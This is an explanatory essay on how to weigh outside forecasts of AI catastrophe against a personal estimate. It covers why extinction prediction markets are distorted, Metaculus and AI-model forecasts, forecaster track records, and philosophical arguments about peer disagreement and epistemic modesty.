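Prediction markets update every day. A contract's price normally approximates a probability because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by trading against it, but this doesn't work for human extinction.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by the end of 2100, and every trader agrees with the reader that the chance is 4%. In an ordinary market, a "yes" contract would cost 4 cents and a "no" contract 96 cents. But the "yes" contract is worthless because its owner will be dead when it pays. The "no" contract pays $1 in 74 years, so someone who buys it for 96 cents earns 4 cents over that time. In a savings account at 4% interest, the same 96 cents would grow to about $17.50. The "no" contract is as good as the savings account only if it costs 5.5 cents or less.

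Exchanges typically create a "yes" and a "no" contract together, once the two buyers have put up the dollar that one of the contracts will eventually pay. Here a "yes" buyer who cares only about the payout would offer nothing and a "no" buyer would offer 5.5 cents, so no contracts would be created. If somebody does buy "yes" contracts, for fun or out of conviction, traders have no financial reason to correct the price until it passes 94.5 cents. The price could therefore be anywhere below 94.5 cents even if everyone believes the probability is 4%.

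A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most winners alive to collect, but their money is still locked up. If $p$ is the true probability, $r$ the yearly interest rate and $T$ the number of years until the contract pays, betting "no" beats saving only when the "yes" price is above

$$1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}$$

The table applies this to the LEAP experts' unconditional medians, at 4% interest.

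| Deadline | True probability | "Yes" price above which betting "no" pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 16 cents |
| 2050 | 2% | 62 cents |
| 2100 | 5% | 95 cents |

A price of 10 cents is compatible with a true probability of 0.3%, even with a deadline about four years away. An exchange could remove most of this distortion by paying interest on deposits, but it still could not pay a winner who had died.

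Manifold, a popular prediction market site, uses play money called mana. The pseudonymous forum user Scrooge McDuck complains in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that its extinction markets trade more like opinion polls, because "yes" holders would have to be dead to win and "no" holders can get better returns elsewhere. People on such a site may trade to state an opinion or climb a leaderboard. They may also buy "yes" hoping to sell at a higher price after the next alarming headline, in which case the price reflects how worried they expect other traders to become. A price jump in September 2026 would mostly have reflected other people seeing the same news as the reader.

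In June 2026, a market created by the Manifold user Dillard on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders. That is well above the reader's 4%, but for the reasons above it shouldn't worry her. Most markets on the subject are much smaller. According to *AI Doom Markets*, a list of them, many are not liquid, meaning they have so few traders that one modest bet can move the price. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* market on a million deaths had eight traders, and its prices implied a 78% chance by 2100.

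Another market is meant to avoid the problem that people who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to poll experts in 2100 about the probability that people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. One commenter asked how the market should resolve if the creator is dead by then. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. Winners can collect only after 75 years, and they win by predicting the opinions of survivors, who may well decide that the risk was never so high.

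### What Metaculus forecasters say

Metaculus combines forecasters' probabilities into a community prediction. Forecasters don't tie up any money, so forgone interest doesn't distort the result. But a question about 2100 won't be scored until then, so forecasters have little reason to answer it carefully.

The question closest to the reader's is in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), where forecasters give the probability that AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. In August 2025 the community prediction was 28%, from 410 forecasters, with a displayed range of 13% to 54%. To get the chance of an AI catastrophe, the reader has to multiply this figure by the probability that any global catastrophe occurs. Comparing her estimate directly with the 28% would make her look like an optimist.

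Metaculus has a separate question on whether the population will fall by at least 10% in any five years by 2100. It stood at 30% when AI's share was 37%, and multiplying the two gives 11%. If the 30% still held in August 2025, when AI's share was 28%, the product had fallen to about 8%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, quoted Metaculus at 5% for an AI-caused fall of this size in October 2024. The reader can therefore get 5%, 8% or 11% from the same website, depending on which questions she combines and when she looks. The question about AI's share refers to an AI "failure-mode", which suggests loss of control and not deliberate misuse, so her 16% is a better comparison than her 20%.

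AI's share fell from 36.9% in Metaculus' count of January 2025 to 28% seven months later, while AI systems improved a good deal. Thirty forecasters joined in between, and they may have been less worried than the others. The share can also fall when AI risk hasn't changed. Suppose AI gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and everything else 10%, so AI's share is a third (ignoring overlap). If a political crisis raises the other risks to 15%, AI's share falls to a quarter.

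A companion question on Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. In December 2024 the forecast was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. Multiplied by the 11%, this gives about a 5% chance of near-extinction. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a review of these questions, found that the median date for an AI catastrophe, if one happens, had settled between 2035 and 2037. This agrees with the reader's own estimate, which puts half of her risk before the autumn of 2036.

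### Questions a market can settle

A good market question resolves within a year or two, concerns an event the winners would survive, and is settled by a published source that everyone accepts. Interest matters much less over such a short period. If a one-year contract pays $1 for an event with a 10% chance, betting "no" has a higher expected return than 4% interest once "yes" costs more than about 13.5 cents, so the price can't rise much higher than that.

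*AI Doom Markets* includes questions of roughly this kind, such as whether any military operation to slow AI development will take place by 2030. The Manifold market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is about whether the median in the next AI Impacts survey will exceed 5%. It stood at 64% in March 2026. The 64% is a forecast of a survey result, so it can't serve as an estimate of the risk, but readers will be able to check it against the survey.

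Forecasting questions are hard to word clearly. In LEAP's Wave 9, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

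Scrooge McDuck proposes asking about death tolls small enough to check, and notes that many kinds of disaster follow a power law, meaning that each time the death toll grows by a given factor, the probability of a disaster at least that large shrinks by a constant factor. One could then extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. Suppose markets gave a 40% chance to an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths and 20% to one with at least 10,000. The probability halves for each hundredfold increase, so a disaster with at least 800 million deaths would have a chance of about 3.7%. If the second price were 16%, the chance would be about 1.7%. A four-point error in one price more than halves the result, and thin markets are often off by more than that. The method also assumes that an AI takeover is a very large version of a small accident, which many people worried about takeover would deny.

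In 2024, Samotsvety's forecasters answered a question between these extremes, the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. Six of them answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published 10%, which it got by averaging the log-odds. The median is 13% and the mean is 17%. One forecaster said he went back and forth between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested polling himself and averaging the results. Since a practised forecaster's answer can vary that much, a shift of a few points in a reader's own estimate over a week may not mean she has learned anything.

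### Forecasts by AI models

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. It uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI, with at most one from each family. At launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute asks each model the same questions and publishes the median forecast.

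The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts therefore attribute the danger to future systems, as Evan Hubinger does. They imply an average risk of about 0.14% a year between autumn 2027 and the end of 2030, roughly fourteen times the risk in the first year.

AIRO's median for 2100 is more than twice the LEAP experts' 5%, and the reader's odds are about 1.8 times AIRO's. The dashboard also has a question on human disempowerment, which she can compare with her 24%. She should read its figures for smaller incidents with care, because they can count economic damage as well as deaths. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

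For 2050, three of the four models roughly agree, and Opus 5's forecast is much lower. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest forecast, 7.5%, a fivefold difference in odds. The median, 6%, is the average of the middle two forecasts. Neither of those can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%.

The institute also asked each model what it would forecast if AI abilities in March 2027 reached the 75th percentile of its own expectations. The forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A reader who doubles her odds after one impressive product launch has moved about twice as far in log-odds as the models would after half a year of unusually fast progress, though her question runs to 2100 and theirs to 2030.

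### The claim that models match superforecasters

The institute's argument for trusting these forecasts rests largely on ForecastBench, its own test of AI forecasting. According to Epoch AI, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come automatically from databases of share prices, economic statistics and the like, and others come from prediction platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus.

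*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of language models in October 2025. By July 2026 several systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The test therefore found no clear difference between them, but it doesn't show that they are equal. The institute acknowledges this, and also that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

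Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to the comparison, though the company has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It argues that the human score comes from people who forecast once, in July 2024, and largely alone, while superforecasters normally work in teams and keep revising. It also says that some of the questions from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, test access to data more than judgment. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a further objection that superforecasters on LEAP had raised: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

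Its most important objection for AIRO concerns copying. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows models the current market price, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, followed this up with 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by repeating the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. (The superforecasters had seen the prices too.)

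Dominus also compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. These baseline runs are much simpler than Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models, so they probably understate how well the best AI forecasters can do without the price. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews Metaculus' own comparisons up to May, in which its professional forecasters beat the bots every time, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) expected parity within about six months.

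No good market price exists for the question AIRO's models forecast. The only numbers they could use are Manifold's distorted prices and published human estimates.

### Whether AI forecasts are independent

AI models learn from text that people wrote, including the articles, surveys and forum arguments from which the reader took her 20%. Their estimates are close to some human ones. AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 is almost the same as the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. When researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 models, the result was 10%, the same as the AI researchers' median in 2024. The match alone can't show whether the models repeated those numbers or weighed the same arguments and reached similar conclusions.

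If automated forecasters do repeat published numbers, they will also repeat the mistakes in them. The institute's announcement of AIRO says that Dario Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In his actual answer, he mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline, and a model that learns from such reports can't easily tell that the terms have changed.

Agreement among the four models adds less than it seems to, because they come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text. Statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ forecasts have errors of the same size, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

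$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI catastrophe, but if it were 0.8, four models would be worth about 1.2.

The wide gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra is some evidence of independence, since the text they share evidently doesn't determine their answers. But the gap may only mean that the companies trained their models to talk differently about AI risk, a subject in which both have a commercial interest. The models are much more clearly independent of the reader's own wishes and friends.

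That makes AIRO more useful for checking a change in an estimate than its level, provided that the same models are on the dashboard at both dates. For example, if the two middle forecasts for 2050 are 5% and 7%, and a new model with a 7% forecast replaces Opus 5, the four forecasts become 5%, 7%, 7% and 7.5%. The median rises from 6% to 7% although no model has changed its forecast. AIRO publishes each model's forecast separately, so the reader can avoid this problem by recording one model's forecast and comparing it with the same model's a month later.

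## Checking which forecasters have earned trust

The reader can now compare her 20% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 with four outside figures: about 2% from the tournament's superforecasters, 5% from the LEAP experts, and about 12% each from the tournament's AI experts and the AI models on AIRO. The natural way to choose among them is to check who has been right before, and superforecasters earned their title through accurate past forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

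Three hundred days is about 1% of the time left until 2100, and researchers know much less about forecasts over decades. One reason, which Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses, is that long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored some judgments from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Expertise therefore sometimes helps over such periods, though it would have been hard to say beforehand on which of those two subjects.

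### The first 38 answers

The 2022 tournament is a more direct test because its organisers wrote exact questions and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. The 38 questions cover nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament, not 59, most likely because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

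Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The reader is probably more like that sample than like the superforecasters or experts, which is a reason to consult the tournament's participants.

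The institute also tried two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

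The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This limits what anyone can conclude from a good score. The no-change rule gives an AI catastrophe a probability of zero, so it will score well every year until one happens. Similarly, it had a good record on pandemics at the end of 2019, just before COVID-19 spread worldwide.

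### The AI questions

Both groups did badly on the AI questions. Four of the resolved questions asked about well-known tests. MATH consists of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

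| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If someone had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress, Bayes' rule would now shift her trust towards the experts, in proportion to the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1. But multiplying treats the four results as independent, and faster-than-expected improvement in language models probably caused them all. If the results count as one surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1, which is probably closer to a fair figure.

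Even that lead may not come from knowing more about AI, because the experts made the opposite mistake on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. People who work on a technology may tend to expect fast progress in it.

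### Underestimating progress and underestimating danger

When forecasters turn out to have been too sceptical about AI's abilities, how much their estimates of its dangers should rise depends on why those estimates were low. Suppose two sceptics both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.5%. The first thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 25% chance of killing a tenth of humanity if it does. The second puts those chances at 90% and 2.8%. The olympiad result might persuade the first to raise his 10% to 30%, which would triple his overall estimate to 7.5%. The second might become 99% sure that powerful AI will arrive, but that would raise his overall estimate only to about 2.8%.

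The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study were mostly closer to the second kind. They expected very capable AI by 2100 but not disaster, so a benchmark score is weak evidence against their view.

Forecasters' conditional answers give a rough idea of how large the correction should be. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubles if progress by 2030 is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. The tournament superforecasters' median probability of extinction was about 4.4 times as high when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. If the same factor applied to their 2.13% for AI catastrophe, that estimate would rise to about 9%, less than half of the reader's 20%.

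This correction depends on how well the forecasters understood what fast progress would bring, and those who misjudged the speed may have misjudged the consequences too. It also applies only to the 2022 figures. Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI more than experts have, so scaling up their 2026 forecasts by the same factor would partly correct the same mistake twice.

### Whether the accurate forecasters were more worried

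The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It scored every participant on the resolved questions, divided them into quarters by accuracy, and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result from the same tournament, in which participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. Accuracy about real events was not linked to lower estimates, so the earlier result may have more to do with knowing the forecasting community than with being good at predicting events.

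A correlation near zero could also hide a real one. Nobody's score on a few dozen questions is a pure measure of skill, because luck contributes as well. Let $R$ be the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill, and assume for simplicity that the risk estimates contain no noise of their own. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

If more skilful forecasters give lower risk estimates, with a true correlation of −0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in scores is skill, the observed correlation would be about −0.13. With all 169 participants included, it would need to be about 0.15 in size to reach the usual threshold for significance. The test could therefore miss a moderate link in either direction, so the result is best read as a failure to find evidence of a link, as the institute reads it.

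In this tournament, the superforecasters' record was no better than that of experts answering in their own fields, and people with better records didn't give lower estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. The usual reason for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimate, that they have a better record, therefore doesn't hold here. They may still be right about AI catastrophe, but the reader would have to be persuaded by their arguments.

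The case for trusting the experts is no stronger. They were less surprised by AI progress, which matters for predicting when a capability will arrive. But an expert's 12% estimate depends heavily on what powerful AI would do to people, and forecasting a maths score well is no evidence of being right about that.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an early book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, the result favors the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it favors the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Some other questions won't separate the groups at all. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

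### Newer records

Forecasts made since the tournament have also usually been too low. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast.

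The result was less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total that AI systems had solved. The forecast was still wrong, but on a test with so few problems, a modest improvement can look like five years of progress.

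In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median, and the experts' median would be right only if the record rose by just 18 minutes in the more than seven months left in the year.

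Forecasts were more accurate in a separate survey about AI progress during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median was 20 points too low. One miss proves little, but this one is concerning because it came on the test most closely related to a real danger. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters for 2025 also underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

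Metaculus has a longer record, though its analysis of its own AI questions dates from 2023. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date. It measured the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The community's forecasts scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

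Critics had called the community's performance close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfect forecaster can't score near zero on uncertain events. If an event's true probability is 30%, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, its score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

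The questions about numbers and dates gave a clearer result. Their score averages the Brier scores of every yes-or-no question that the forecast implies, such as whether an event will happen before 2027 or before 2028. The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. A commenter noted that Metaculus was evaluating its own platform's forecasts. Metaculus itself warned that a good record across topics as varied as funding, laws and hardware doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular AI question.

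A much larger study appeared in October 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), it covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. In general, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. That bias matters more than the general accuracy when the question is about mass death.

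AI forecasters raise the same problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Astral Codex Ten treats their skill on ordinary questions as established and asks how quickly it declines on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. AIRO's estimate of how much fast progress would raise the risk is a conditional forecast, so it deserves less confidence than the models' scores on ordinary questions suggest.

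### The argument that no record could settle it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a trustworthy group of forecasters here. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI catastrophe. They reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction, in which they write that such probabilities are still "not the result of a validated model or method".

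One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer can do this with thousands of drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and argue that these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

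Another approach is to calculate the probability from theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and government.

When a forecast rests on personal judgment, the forecaster asks others to trust it because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, their election record would not convince anyone.

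They add a mathematical argument about rare events. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and the difference in score there is tiny. For a floor of $\varepsilon$, G's average Brier score is worse than F's by an amount of order $\varepsilon^3$, while random variation in the average over $N$ events is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Detecting the difference therefore takes $N$ of order $1/\varepsilon^6$, which for a 1% floor is a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it takes about a hundred million.

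These numbers assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still far too many in practice. The reader's problem is easier in one respect, because she is choosing between figures like 2% and 12% rather than between 1% and one in a million. If 2% were right, around 45 comparable and independent events would on average produce odds of 20 to 1 against the people saying 12%. But history doesn't contain 45 events comparable to an AI catastrophe, so their first objection is the main one, and the arithmetic about rare events adds little to it.

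Their argument that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers is weaker. They say that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk does best by reporting the mean of the values she considers possible, and that the high values dominate the mean. But the mean is the right answer. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, the probability of the disaster is about 2.5%, so a scoring rule that leads her to report 2.5% hasn't inflated her forecast.

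Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to rely on anyone's estimates, they would choose the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. The tournament's accuracy results, which came out after they wrote that, remove much of the reason for that choice.

### What remains for a private decision

The most effective reply to the essay is that if nobody can validate a figure of 10%, nobody can validate a figure near zero either, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a probability. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the authors' site, then called AI Snake Oil, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and asked how the authors could then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

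Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof isn't equal. A state that limits people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess is not enough. Whoever wants the restriction therefore has to defend the risk estimate behind it. This is a principle about legitimate government, and someone who thinks the risk is high can still accept it.

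The objection about justifying restrictions on other people doesn't apply to the reader, who restricts nobody and owes nobody a justification when she decides how much to pay into a pension. She also can't avoid the question by declining to estimate the risk, since paying in the full amount or nothing implies some view about the future. The essay grants that forecasts may help private decision-makers, but its objection to the evidence still applies to her. She can use the outside figures to learn how unusual her 20% is among people who have studied the subject, but even if a hundred of them agreed with her, that wouldn't validate it.

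Narayanan and Kapoor think people can earn trust by forecasting AI milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, because these events recur and their outcomes can be checked. But they warn that test results are a poor guide to the wider world. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

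The reader's estimate divides at roughly the same point. Forecasters with good records on AI progress can help her check the 80% chance she gives to AI displacing humans as the main force in the world by 2100, and in a few years she will know more about which of them to believe. Nobody has a record on the second part, her 25% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity if that happened. She can only check that number by comparing reasons, and she hasn't written down her own yet.

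## Deciding how much weight the outside figures get

Past accuracy gives the reader no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 2.13% to the AI experts' 12%, or the reverse, so she needs another way to decide how far to move from her own 20%. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of her problem. They call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, and ask what such people should do when they reach different conclusions.

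### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. He gets $43 each and a friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. He thinks he should now treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right. Similarly, if two weather forecasters with equally good Brier scores study the same data, and one gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

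Christensen uses the example of two doctors to argue that forecasters who disagree can't each keep their own number just because both are being reasonable. In treating a very sick patient, one doctor gives theory A a 65% chance and theory B 35%, and the other reverses the figures. The treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports his colleague's view just as well as his own, he can hardly put the patient through that pain because he happens to favor A.

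Elga (2007) gives the main argument for weighting a peer's opinion the same as one's own in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Two equally good judges of horse races watch a long series of close finishes and sometimes disagree about the winner. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident in his own call each time they disagree, then after 20 disagreements he would be about 95% sure that he had been right more often than his friend, without learning any of the results. He could then conclude that he was the better judge just because his friend kept disagreeing with him, which is absurd.

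Elga's rule also covers people who are not equally reliable. When someone disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking through the question, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. If you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and a friend says $280, you can keep your answer, because you would have said in advance that anyone who gave such an implausible figure had probably made a mistake.

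To apply Elga's rule, the reader can imagine being told, before she read anything about AI, that she would spend a few evenings on articles and podcasts and then disagree with superforecasters who had spent dozens of hours on the question. She would have been unlikely to bet that her own estimate was the more accurate one. Under the rule, she can't change that bet later because the superforecasters' arguments seem weak to her, since her judgment of those arguments is part of the dispute.

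### Holding one's ground

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that giving a peer's estimate the same weight as your own ignores the evidence itself. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis a 20% probability. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. If both move to 50%, the one who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it.

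His other example is worse for the equal weight rule. The evidence supports 30%, but two people misjudge it and say 70% and 90%. After they meet and split the difference, the rule counts their shared 80% as reasonable, although neither person's confidence was reasonable before. A median p(doom) from a group of like-minded people could be mistaken in the same way.

Kelly thinks a person should take account of everything, including both the original evidence and the opinions of peers, and that how much the opinions count depends on how strong the original evidence is. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it separately to colleagues, who all call it unsound. He thinks she should lose some confidence, even though she is right.

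This protects the reader less than it seems to, because it helps people who have examined a substantial body of evidence and judged it well, and she has mostly read other people's conclusions. Kelly grants that an outsider who knows only that two equally informed people say 20% and 80% can reasonably settle on 50%. The reader knows only a little more than that outsider.

### Deferring to the experts

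A stronger position is that she should give her own opinion almost no weight. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should nearly always adopt the view that an idealised consensus of experts would hold, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally competent person. Where others know far more, he compares one's own brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, so consulting the sundial adds nothing for someone who can read the clock.

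People usually resist this by finding fault with the experts, and Lewis asks them a good question: "How are you better?" The reader could fairly complain that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress and that the tournament's experts were a self-selected group of worried people. Neither complaint makes her estimate more reliable than theirs, because she has no record of predicting AI progress and she also came to the subject through worried people.

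One critic of modesty objects that it makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Someone who asks only how reliable people are when they think their reasoning is good will get a discouraging answer, whatever her training or practice. By the same logic, the critic says, anyone who thinks she is awake should give a one-in-three chance to being asleep, because many dreamers also think they are awake. The critic adds that modest people should believe in God with about the average confidence of everyone on Earth, perhaps 80%.

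Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts most believers because they didn't form the belief independently of one another, and discounts philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because believers are more likely to take up the subject. These adjustments are sensible, but they require much personal judgment about whose opinion counts, and modesty was supposed to make such judgment less important. He acknowledges that settling hard cases starts to look like ordinary argument about the subject.

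The critic accepts some deference. He once spent about two months writing a teaching script against a colleague's advice. It failed, and since then he has hesitated to disagree with her when she has heard his reasons and still thinks he is wrong. He thinks people should use experience to learn whose judgment is better than theirs, and should use everything they know about themselves.

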